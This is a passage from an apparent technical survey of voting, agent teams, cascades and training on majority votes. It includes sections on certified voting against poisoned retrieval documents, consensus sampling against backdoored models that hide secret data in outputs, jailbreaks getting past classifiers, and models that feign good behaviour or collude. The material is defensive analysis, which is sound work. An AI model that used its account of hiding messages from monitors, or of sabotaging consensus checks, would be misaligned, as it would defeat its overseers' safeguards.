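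The total included training, which strongly affects the comparison. Making a model M times larger multiplies the cost of both training it and running it. By the usual estimate, training takes three times as much computation per token as generating text. For the same total, the small model can therefore use

M + 3(M − 1) × (training tokens / generated tokens)

times as many tokens per answer. If M is 14 and the developer generates as many tokens as it trained on, the small model can use 53 times as many. If the developer generates ten times as many, this falls to 18. Heavy use therefore favours the larger model. A company that buys answers from a provider doesn't face this calculation directly, since it pays for training only through the price.

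Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, because current models learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Newer studies compare giving all the thinking tokens to one model with splitting them among several agents. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single model with five multi-agent designs on questions that require combining several facts. In one design, several workers answered independently and a judge chose the best answer. The single model was best or statistically tied for best at every token budget except 100, which left almost no room for reasoning. With 500 tokens, a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model scored 38.3% on one of the tests when working alone and 31.9% in the design with workers and a judge.

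Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to be an exception on the other test, where it scored 60% alone and 66% in a debate with the same budget. But Tran and Kiela found that Gemini produced more visible thinking when the requested budget was split over several calls than when it was given to one call, so the debate may have used more computation.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument for the single model. An agent writes its messages from the text it has, so they can't contain more information about the answer than that text does. An ideal model with the full text would therefore do at least as well as one that read only the messages. Real models use long or cluttered text imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela expect multi-agent systems to become competitive in those cases. Voting could also help real models, because it reduces random errors, which an ideal model wouldn't make.

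### Teams of agents

The results are more mixed when agents have to use tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across six benchmarks and nine models, with the same tools and similar computing budgets. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator succeeded on 63.1% of tasks, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. But on planning tasks in Minecraft, the same kind of team succeeded on 28.2%, compared with 56.8% for a single agent. The average effect of using a team, across all kinds of team and all benchmarks, was close to zero.

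Records of the runs help explain the difference. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation while others read company filings or looked at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up the recipe, move the materials and craft the object. The team of agents assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

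| System | Success rate | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent agents, answers joined together | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Agents with a coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Coordinator and direct discussion | 45.2% | 44.3 |

Teams with a coordinator took almost four times as many turns as a single agent and succeeded about as often. Kim, Gu and their colleagues also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 21.5 for coordinated teams. An average attempt used about 4,800 tokens, so these can't be literal counts. At most, they show the systems' relative efficiency. The independent agents aren't a test of voting, because the system joined their answers without comparing them.

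*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents serving simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. Each team had one agent that talked to the customer, one that used the company's tools and one that advised on policy. With a limit on output tokens, teams scored 28 points lower than single agents on average. Without the limit, in the two settings where earlier work predicted a benefit, the team at best matched the single agent and used 5.5 times as many tokens. The team didn't measurably reduce wrongful changes to the company's records, the main errors the extra agents were supposed to catch.

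But the teams had a serious design fault. The agent that planned the work couldn't see the tool descriptions, and the tool agent carried out only about a quarter of its instructions to change records exactly as written. A better-designed team might have done much better. But the limit ignored input tokens, and in a pilot the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote. Counting the prompts that several agents have to read would make a team look more expensive.

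Simple voting has done better than elaborate teams in some of these comparisons. Yang and Shi cite work by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which automatically designed teams mostly did worse than a vote of five samples, even when the teams cost up to ten times as much. A difficult mathematics test was the exception.

### Sending only some questions to the strong model

Another way to save money is to use the strong model only where the cheap one is likely to fail. A router chooses the model from the question alone, and even the best router in Chen's study achieved almost none of the possible gain. Two routers with more complex designs did worse than always using the best single model, and one of them lost more accuracy than perfect routing could have gained.

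In a cascade, the cheaper model answers first, and its answers determine whether the question goes to a stronger model. Chen had GPT-5-nano answer each question five times and passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8 when the answers disagreed too much. GPT-5-nano's vote was right 74.8% of the time, and Opus was right 92.1% of the time. On questions held back from tuning, the cascade was 11.4 points more accurate than sending randomly chosen questions to Opus at the same cost. Agreement between answers was therefore a much more useful signal than the wording of the question. The cascade's advantage nearly disappeared when Chen added enough random noise to make this signal almost useless.

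The cascade was worthwhile only when the user required more accuracy than GPT-5-nano could provide. Using GPT-5-nano for everything gave the lowest cost per right answer. A cascade also misses errors that the cheap model repeats. In the worked example, drawing two cheap answers and using the strong model when they disagree would cost about 2.8 units. It would be right 93.6% of the time if the strong model kept its usual accuracy on those questions. Both figures are almost the same as for three cheap votes.

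### Whether voting helps less as models improve

For independent errors on yes-or-no questions, a vote of three raises accuracy by

q(1 − q)(1 − 2q),

where q is the model's error rate. The gain is largest when the model is right about 79% of the time.

| Model's accuracy | Gain from three votes | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.8 points | 12% |
| 79% | 9.6 points | 46% |
| 90% | 7.2 points | 72% |
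| 97% | 2.7 points | 91% |
| 99% | 1.0 point | 97% |

Above 79% accuracy, a better model gains fewer points from voting because it has fewer errors to remove. Each answer still costs the same, so removing each error costs more. Voting could still be worthwhile for a very accurate model if mistakes are expensive, since it would remove nearly all the remaining errors. But this depends on the errors being independent, and in the earlier comparison of models on public leaderboards, more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers.

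Kim and Gu's team found a similar pattern for teams of agents. Adding agents tended to help when a single agent succeeded on less than about 45% of tasks and to hurt above that. This rule correctly predicted whether the best team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, although the statistical evidence for it was weaker once they accounted for having only six benchmarks. Yang and Shi tested two cases below 45%, where the rule predicted a benefit, and the teams did worse by 13 and 22 points. The threshold therefore doesn't seem to apply to every kind of work, and it wasn't derived from majority voting.

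### Commercial modes that use more computation

Several companies sell extra computation as a setting, so customers don't have to build a wrapper. *GPT-6 Astra Pro*, from the model reseller OpenRouter, describes OpenAI's pro mode as the same model as GPT-6 Astra but with far more reasoning tokens. A typical request costs several times as much and takes much longer. The extra tokens could come from parallel attempts, longer reasoning or both. OpenAI previously charged a higher price per token for this kind of service. TechRepublic reported in March 2025 that o1-pro cost $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens, ten times as much as o1.

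Google is more explicit about running attempts in parallel. *Deep Think in the Gemini app* (Willison, 2025) quotes Google's description of a mode that explores different ideas before settling on an answer. At launch, only subscribers to a $250-a-month plan could use it. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports that a later version scored 50.5% on a test of advanced theoretical physics and reached gold-medal level on the written parts of the 2025 international physics and chemistry olympiads. These scores show that the whole system is capable, but they don't measure what the mode adds. Measuring that would require running the same model on the same questions with the mode off, and recording the cost of both runs.

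### Deciding with a small test set

A company can make that comparison itself with a few hundred questions that have known answers. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, note that such tests estimate reliability only for inputs like those tested, so the questions should resemble real work. They also recommend recording the model's answers before any other component changes them. In one study they describe, GPT-4 wrote valid plans for 40 of 100 problems at first and for 88 after a validator sent back its mistakes. Both numbers are useful, but the second measures GPT-4 and the validator together.

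The company should run each candidate model about ten times on every question and record the results for each question. It can then use them to calculate the effect of a vote without assuming that every question is equally hard. If a model is right on a question in 7 of 10 runs, 98 of the 120 possible groups of three runs contain at least two right answers, so a vote of three would be right about 82% of the time. Averaging this figure over all the questions estimates the accuracy of the vote. More votes probably wouldn't help on questions that the model gets wrong every time.

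The same records show the co-failure rate, which is the share of questions that both models get wrong. Suppose the strong model is right on 97% of questions and both models fail on 2%. Even a perfect method of choosing between their answers could reach only 98%, so it would remove at most one error per 100 questions. If running the cheap model as well costs 1 unit per question, each error removed would cost at least 100 units. Chen recommends making this calculation before building anything, because no router or vote can pay for itself if even the largest possible gain is worth less than its cost.

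Checks need the same comparison. Samani and Atkeson describe a test in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans, 45 of them invalid. It caught only 7 of the invalid plans and wrongly rejected 1 of the 55 valid ones. The check was worth using only if avoiding 7 bad plans outweighed running 100 checks and losing 1 good plan. Current judges are better than GPT-4, but the same calculation applies to them.

Finally, the company has to estimate what an error costs. The full cost per question is the price of an answer plus the error rate times the cost of an error. The table shows this full cost for the example in which the cheap model always gets 6% of questions wrong.

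| Loss from one error | One cheap answer | Three cheap votes | One strong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 3.0 | 4.3 | 10.6 |
| 100 units | 11.0 | 9.5 | 13.0 |
| 500 units | 51.0 | 35.5 | 25.0 |

A small test can't settle close decisions. A model that is right 97% of the time will make about nine errors on 300 questions, but it could easily make five or fourteen by chance. If the options differ by only a percentage point or two, the company should either test more questions or choose the simpler system. It should also repeat the test when prices or models change. Chen estimates that the cost of a given level of capability at the frontier fell about 14-fold between 2024 and 2026, so a stronger model that is too expensive today may soon cost less than voting with a weaker one.

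## Whether voting and checking hold against attackers

If five models each err independently on 10% of questions, their majority vote gives ordinary customers a wrong answer less than 1% of the time. But an attacker who tries 1,000 different inputs will almost certainly find one on which the vote fails, and can then reuse it. The average error rate is therefore a poor measure of how well the system is protected against someone who chooses the inputs.

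Attackers also undermine independence, because they look for inputs on which all the models fail together. Designers of distributed computer systems have long planned for this worst case. They call a component Byzantine if it may do anything, including whatever would cause the most harm, and they prove that the system still works if only a limited share of its components are Byzantine. A vote can have the same kind of guarantee if the designer limits how many votes an attacker can control and proves that the result holds however the attacker uses them.

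### A vote with a proof

Many systems answer questions by searching for documents and giving them to a model. If the model reads nine documents in one prompt, a single document planted by an attacker can change the answer, for example by including an instruction to ignore the other eight. The system can instead ask the model nine times, with one document each time, and take a majority vote, so that each document affects only one vote.

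Suppose the right answer wins by 7 votes to 2. If an attacker replaces two of the documents behind it, the right answer still wins by 5 to 4, but if the attacker replaces three, it loses by 4 to 5. In general, a lead of d votes survives m poisoned documents whenever 2m is less than d. This holds whatever the poisoned documents contain, even if nobody recognises them.

The system can use the same arithmetic when some of the documents may already be poisoned. If the vote is 7 to 2 and at most two of the nine documents are poisoned, replacing the poisoned ones with clean documents would not change the winner. This doesn't prove that the winning answer is correct, since seven clean pages can repeat the same mistake. The proof fails if the attacker can get three pages into the search results.

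The idea became well known through image classifiers. An attacker can change the pixels of a photograph so slightly that people don't notice, yet make a classifier mislabel it. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published a defence called randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the image and returns the label that most copies receive. A small change to the image barely alters the range of noisy copies, so it can move only a limited share of the votes. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets a share p of the votes, no change smaller than

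σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A label with 84% of the votes is safe against changes up to σ, and one with 97.7% against changes up to 2σ.

This protection lowered accuracy on unaltered images. With one noise setting, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with about 76% for a normal classifier of the same design. For 49% of the photographs, its label was provably correct even after small changes to the image. Doubling the noise extended the proofs to larger changes but reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs to 57%.

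Xiang and colleagues brought the approach to document search in 2024 with RobustRAG, which they describe as "isolate-then-aggregate". Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so one version collects keywords from the separate answers, discards any that appear in too few of them, and has the model write a final answer from the rest. ReliabilityRAG (2025) looks for a large set of documents that don't contradict one another and favors those the search engine ranks highly, on the assumption that attackers find it harder to reach the top places.

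Reading documents separately also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. To work out how old a founder was when a company went public, a model may need a birth date from one document and a listing date from another. The system could read the nine documents in three groups of three, but one poisoned document could then control its whole group's vote. A 3–0 result would survive only one poisoned document, while a 9–0 result among separate documents would survive four.

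### Consensus sampling

Long answers almost never match, so *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) compares the probabilities that different models assign to an answer instead of counting votes. The paper addresses harm that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a credit card number hidden in an ordinary-looking picture or a weakness planted in a long program. It cites proofs that some hidden messages are undetectable from the output alone. But a model that hides a message gives that exact output a much higher probability than other models do.

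The method needs k models that can generate answers and calculate the probability of any given answer. The designer assumes that at least s of them are safe but doesn't know which.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Have every model calculate the probability that it would have given exactly that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
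4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose a system uses three models and its designer assumes that two are safe. The models give an ordinary answer probabilities of 4%, 5% and 6%. The two smallest average 4.5%, which is 90% of the 5% average for all three, so the system accepts this answer 90% of the time. Suppose instead that one model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. That model gives a harmful answer a probability of 30%, while the other two give it 0.001%. The two smallest average 0.001% and all three average about 10%, so the system accepts this answer about one time in 10,000.

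The guarantee follows from the acceptance rule. The chance of drawing a particular answer in a given round is the average of the probabilities that all k models assign to it. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance gives the chance of returning that answer in that round, which equals the average of the s smallest probabilities. This can't be higher than the average among the s safe models, so an unsafe model can't raise the chance of returning a harmful answer in any round above that average. Over R rounds, the chance of returning a harmful answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This bound holds for any definition of harm, so the method doesn't require one.

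How often the system abstains depends on overlap, which measures how much probability the safe models give to the same answers. For two models, overlap is the smaller of their two probabilities for each possible answer, added up over all answers. Identical models have an overlap of 100%. Kalai and colleagues show that with three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 20%, the system abstains at most 0.9ᴿ of the time. The table assumes that each safe model gives a harmful answer one time in a million.

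| Rounds allowed (R) | Abstains, at most | Harmful answers per million, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 |
| 4 | 66% | 4 |
| 10 | 35% | 10 |
| 44 | 1% | 44 |

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images. Two sources were ordinary samples from one image model, Janus-Pro-7B, and the third used the same model to hide a 20-digit card number in each picture. The pictures looked normal, but a decoder recovered the number from all 150. Choosing a source at random would return one of these pictures a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four.

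This was an easy test. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, which separately developed models would not do. The third source gave a probability of one to its own picture and zero to every other, which made its pictures stand out as much as possible. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%. The experiment does show that the method behaves as the theory predicts, which is what Kalai and colleagues present it as a check of.

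They also prove that unsafe models can pass on at most log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information in each answer, where R is the number of rounds. With three rounds this is two bits, so a 67-bit card number would take at least 34 answers. The limit applies to each answer separately, so an attacker who can ask enough questions can still collect the whole secret.

### When too few models are safe or they overlap too little

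Consensus sampling fails if the designer overestimates the number of safe models. Suppose two of the three models have the same backdoor and each gives the harmful answer a probability of 30%, while the third gives it zero. The two smallest probabilities average 15% and all three average 20%, so the system accepts the answer 75% of the time. If the designer assumes that only one model is safe, the limit on risk still holds, but any unsafe model can block every answer by giving it a probability of zero. Limiting both risk and abstention requires more than half of the models to be safe.

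Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety training. An attacker using a backdoor would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models. A jailbreak needs no access to the models' training, and some jailbreaks work on many models from different developers. The models themselves have to become safer before the method can protect against these jailbreaks.

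Low overlap is a problem even when every model is safe. Suppose one model typically assigns each token of another model's answer 90% of the probability that the other assigned it. After 100 tokens, it assigns the whole answer only about 0.003% of the other's probability. Two safe models can therefore agree on every fact and still assign almost no probability to each other's wording, so the system will nearly always abstain. Overlap can be much higher for short, tightly specified answers, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas. For now these are the best candidates for the method, although a simple vote can often handle them too. Kalai and colleagues mostly leave increasing overlap in longer text to future work.

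*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025), a follow-up, removes abstention. It also deals with a form of sabotage in which an unsafe model gives good answers very low probabilities so that the system rejects them. The new method records every rejected answer. If all R rounds fail, it shortlists the answers that came closest to acceptance and returns the one whose k − s highest probabilities have the largest sum. Very low probabilities from a saboteur no longer count at this stage. But with three models, one of them unsafe, k − s is 1, so the rule chooses whichever shortlisted answer has the highest probability from any single model, and that may be the answer the unsafe model prefers.

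Returning something every time adds a term to the limit on risk:

R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ.

Here Z is the chance of accepting an answer in one round, and ρ is the chance that the final step returns a harmful one. If Z is 10%, there is a 35% chance that ten rounds pass without an accepted answer. If ρ is also 10%, the final step would return about 35,000 harmful answers per million, while the original method would return at most 10. With 44 rounds, the final step would still return 970, compared with at most 44 for the original method. The term added by the final step becomes negligible only when there are many rounds or the models overlap heavily. The proof also assumes no more rounds than there are models. With three models, three rounds and Z at 10%, the final step would decide 73% of the answers.

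*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* reports that the new method was safer and more useful than the original in experiments and ran at a similar speed. It also describes a version that learns from feedback. When someone judges an answer harmful, the system stops using the model that gave it the highest probability on similar tasks. This version needs a person or checker that can recognise the harm, whereas the original method was designed to work without one.

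### Whether safety belongs to the model

Certified votes and consensus sampling are meant to make a system safe without showing that every part of it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a broader argument, mainly about misuse, in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their example is phishing. A model can write an ordinary email that urges the reader to open a link before a deadline. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees, so the model could avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write emails, including honest marketing.

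They argue that the same is true of biology, where most questions a bioterrorist would ask are about general laboratory work. Disinformation doesn't require false statements, since someone can have a model summarise true news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

A wrapper doesn't automatically solve this problem, because a checker that reads the phishing email has no more context than the model that wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly have in mind defences that work where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also favour having providers review an account's past activity, because hundreds of requests reveal more about someone's purpose than one does.

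*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (O'Keefe, 2024) accepts many of these points but rejects the general rule. It argues that some safeguards make sense inside the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, so developers have to decide case by case. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider safety training useless and say that models should refuse to produce sexual material involving children, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and to hostile instructions hidden in documents, where the model may have enough information to recognise the problem.

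### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, pose a problem for both positions. A developer can recommend a vote, a checker or a monitoring system, but the user decides whether to run it, and someone who intends harm can leave it out. Any safeguard the developer wants to keep must therefore be in the weights, as O'Keefe's position allows. But skilled users can often remove a model's trained refusals with moderate effort. This makes the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer more important, since an email scanner, for example, works the same way whichever model wrote the email.

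Wrappers are still useful to a company that downloads a model to serve its own customers. The company controls the whole system, so it can protect an open model against poisoned documents as well as it could protect a closed one. Consensus sampling may even be easier with an open model, because the company can calculate the probability of any answer, which many commercial services don't allow.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend judging open models by how much risk they add beyond that of existing tools. They judged the added risk to be low for finding software vulnerabilities and substantial for making intimate images of people without their consent. They made the judgement about software in 2024, when models were far less capable at hacking than they are now.

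### One model under two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells one underlying model as two products, Fable and Mythos, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, confirms that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards. That difference must therefore be outside the weights, although both products also have whatever caution Anthropic trained into the model.

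Earlier versions show how the outer safeguards work. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the previous release, describes Fable as Mythos with added classifiers, which are checkers trained to look for forbidden subjects. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it passed certain requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. These requests were about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying the model.

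Anthropic has changed this outer layer several times. In July, Fable 5 returned with a new classifier after being withdrawn under US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in over 99% of cases, the classifier blocked the jailbreak that led to the withdrawal. That rate was measured on one known method, so it is much weaker than a proof that covers every possible attack. Even if only 1% of attempts succeed, an attacker who keeps trying will probably get through.

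In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The classifier had blocked too many harmless requests, but Anthropic kept the restrictions on work that could also be used to cause harm, such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company started with a very broad classifier to avoid delaying the model's release while it refined the safeguard.

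The outer layer also reduces ordinary performance. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post on Fable 5.1, paddo (2026) uses Anthropic's own results to put the loss at 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The cybersecurity safeguards caused this loss on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. paddo also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model, which the safeguards had brought in, so a fallback is one more component that attackers can exploit.

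This arrangement largely supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Anthropic runs the same weights with one set of safeguards for the public and another for approved organisations. The approval process also provides information that a model can't get from a single request, such as who is asking and why. But the arrangement also depends on the models themselves. Axios reports that Opus 4.8 could take over the risky requests because it lacked the reasoning ability to complete them, so part of the protection came from that model's limits. The separation between Fable and Mythos also lasts only while Anthropic keeps the weights to itself, because anyone who had them could run the model without classifiers.

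### Safeguards that fail together

Companies often combine several safeguards in the hope that one will work where another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that this, like voting, depends on failures being independent. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one case in ten billion if they were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together.

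Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend. They asked whether each could fail under seven conditions:

- developers are unwilling to accept its cost;
- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps;
- a model learns early in training to pretend to be well behaved;
- AI systems collude;
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general;
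- judging an answer is not much easier than producing one;
- a model applies its safety training in dangerous ways in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the highly rated ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI rates answers according to written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
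| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge, and training rewards the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter internal activity linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and answers questions but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides tasks among weaker AIs, and their combined work trains a stronger one | 2 |

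The three cheapest training methods, in the first three rows, share almost all their weaknesses, so using them together may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better because each covers most of the other's weaknesses, though both can fail when safety training carries over badly to new situations. The last two techniques have few weaknesses in the table, but companies may not use them because each is expensive or likely to produce less capable systems.

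These counts are based on the judgement of two researchers, Dung and Mai, rather than on measurements, and they call their analysis exploratory. A mark means only that a technique has a real chance of failing under some condition, so two techniques with the same marks could still fail in different cases. The table is also inconsistent with the text in places. For example, it marks no problems with deception or collusion for iterated amplification, but Dung and Mai write in the text that both could occur.

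Like many checkers, four of the seven training techniques compared work only if judging an answer is easier than producing it. If that stops being true in some field, developers could lose a reliable checker and a reliable way to train the model at the same time.

Dung and Mai did not include monitoring and other outer safeguards in the comparison, but consider them promising additions because they work so differently from training. A developer can test whether a classifier adds protection by collecting attacks that get past the model's own training and counting how many the classifier also misses. Attackers will look for methods that are not in the collection, so the count will probably understate how often both safeguards fail together.

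## Whether the gains can be trained into the weights

Developers can use a wrapper to get better answers than the model gives alone, train the model to give those answers directly, and then repeat the process with the wrapper around the improved model. Voting and checking then supply training data as well as being part of the finished system. This approach fits Sutton's claim that search and learning work best in the long run, since each round uses both. But it keeps working only while the wrapper corrects errors that the newly trained model still makes.

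### Reliability amplification

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a scheme of this kind in 2016. Many copies of a weak but well-behaved model work together on problems too hard for one copy. A new model then learns to imitate the group, a step called distillation, and the process repeats with copies of the new model. But errors grow along with ability. If ten copies each have a 1% chance of misbehaving and one bad contribution spoils the result, the group fails almost 10% of the time, and the new model learns to imitate those failures too.

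Christiano's remedy was an extra step called reliability amplification. The system draws three agents, lets them discuss the problem, and has each propose an action. The agents then approve the proposals they find acceptable, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. Suppose each agent independently has a 1% chance of being bad. Two or more are bad only 0.03% of the time, and exactly one is bad 2.9% of the time. Choosing a proposal at random when exactly one agent is bad would leave the failure rate at about 1%. If the two good agents recognise good proposals well enough that the bad agent's proposal wins in only a tenth of those cases, the failure rate falls to about 0.3%.

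The process makes progress only if the model's initial failure rate is low enough. Suppose teamwork multiplies the failure rate by ten, and reliability amplification then works as well as an ideal majority vote of three. If the model starts with a failure rate of 0.1%, teamwork raises it to 1% and reliability amplification lowers it to 0.03%. If the rate starts at 1%, teamwork raises it to 10% and reliability amplification lowers it only to 2.8%, so every round makes the model worse.

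Christiano's scheme is meant for decisions with many acceptable answers, so it demands more of the agents than an ordinary majority vote, which only needs answers that match. The agents must be able to tell good actions from bad ones. If they can't, and one action in 100 is bad, no procedure can bring the failure rate below 1%. They also need roughly equal abilities, because a much cleverer bad agent could steer the others towards errors too subtle for them to notice. On a task with several steps, they need a shared plan. Otherwise the first vote commits the group to one agent's plan, and the other two can't continue if that agent fails.

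The main objection is that the scheme makes failure more common on any input where it is already likely. If an agent fails a question 80% of the time, at least two of three such agents will fail it about 90% of the time, and the new model will learn the failure. Christiano's definition excludes this case by assuming that an agent is good on every input with high probability. It treats inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, called security amplification. Language models don't fit the assumption well, since every sample comes from the same weights and many errors recur on the same questions.

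### Training on majority answers

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned a plain majority vote into a training signal. Their method needs questions but no answer key:

1. Draw 64 answers to a question and find the most frequent one.
2. Give a reward of 1 to each answer that matches it and 0 to the rest.
3. Use reinforcement learning on 32 of these answers to make the rewarded ones more likely.
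4. Repeat with the updated model, which produces new votes.

The table shows accuracy on single attempts before and after training, on two mathematics tests and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
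| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The models trained on the test questions, but without the answers. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one test also improved its results on the other tests, so the model was not just memorising. Gains were smaller where the model knew less. On MATH-500, the smallest model gained 45 points on the easiest questions and 17 on the hardest. Some of the gain may have come from shorter answers, because the system cut off anything over 3,072 tokens. On the easiest questions, the average length fell from 2,339 tokens to 624.

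After training on its own votes, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate with a single answer than it had been with a vote of 64 answers before training. A model that only copied its first votes could not have done better than them. Each round of training improved the model, which made the next round's votes more accurate.

It is less obvious why the method works despite so many wrong votes. On AIME, the first votes picked the right answer to only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute the accurate rewards to the model's wrong answers being widely scattered. Suppose 17% of samples give the most common wrong answer, 5% give the right one, and the rest give various other wrong answers. The vote wrongly rewards the 17% and fails to reward the 5%, but it correctly gives the other 78% no reward. This explains why most rewards are accurate,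 but it doesn't fully explain why the model learns, because the only answers rewarded on this question are wrong.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer a better explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each update uses a large batch of questions, 256 in their main experiment, and changes weights that all questions share. They found that a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in how the model answers it. A wrong vote therefore does little harm unless many wrong votes change the weights in the same direction. On five small models, the average update from votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, to within measurement error.

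They also reversed 20% of the correct rewards at random, and the direction stayed the same. When they instead reversed 20% by a fixed rule that targeted the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, the agreement between the two directions fell from 1 to 0.29, where 0 would mean they were unrelated.

Of 66 hard problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer after 20 training steps, though the model had trained on almost none of them. Training on other problems had corrected these errors, which partly answers the objection to Christiano's scheme. By the same reasoning, training on votes should fail where a model has one misconception that affects many questions.

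### Where training on votes breaks down

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewards based on votes worked as well as rewards based on true answers. Later, the model's samples agreed with one another more and more while its accuracy fell. Adjusting the settings delayed this collapse, but even the most stable version failed after about 1,000 steps. Training on small sets of questions avoided the collapse.

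They also prove that if the majority answer to a question stays the same, its probability approaches 100%, whether it is right or wrong. For example, if each round doubles the odds of an answer that starts with 40% of the votes, it has 96% after five rounds. The proof treats each question separately, so it doesn't account for the help from other questions that Wilson's team measured.

More votes can't correct every wrong majority answer, because some errors remain however many samples the system draws. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these from errors caused by drawing too few samples. Its method trains more cautiously on close votes, and it matched or beat the strongest rival in 24 of 30 comparisons. It can't detect a wrong answer that wins by a large margin, because the votes look the same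 as they would for a right answer. Detecting such errors requires information from outside the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests checking votes with tools, which can stop a popular wrong answer from gaining more votes with each round of training.

### What training against a validator adds

A validator, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests, can supply the rewards instead of a vote. A common method samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, and two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing answers score 0.75 above it and the failing ones 0.25 below. Training then makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

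This suggests that training mostly turns occasional successes into regular ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

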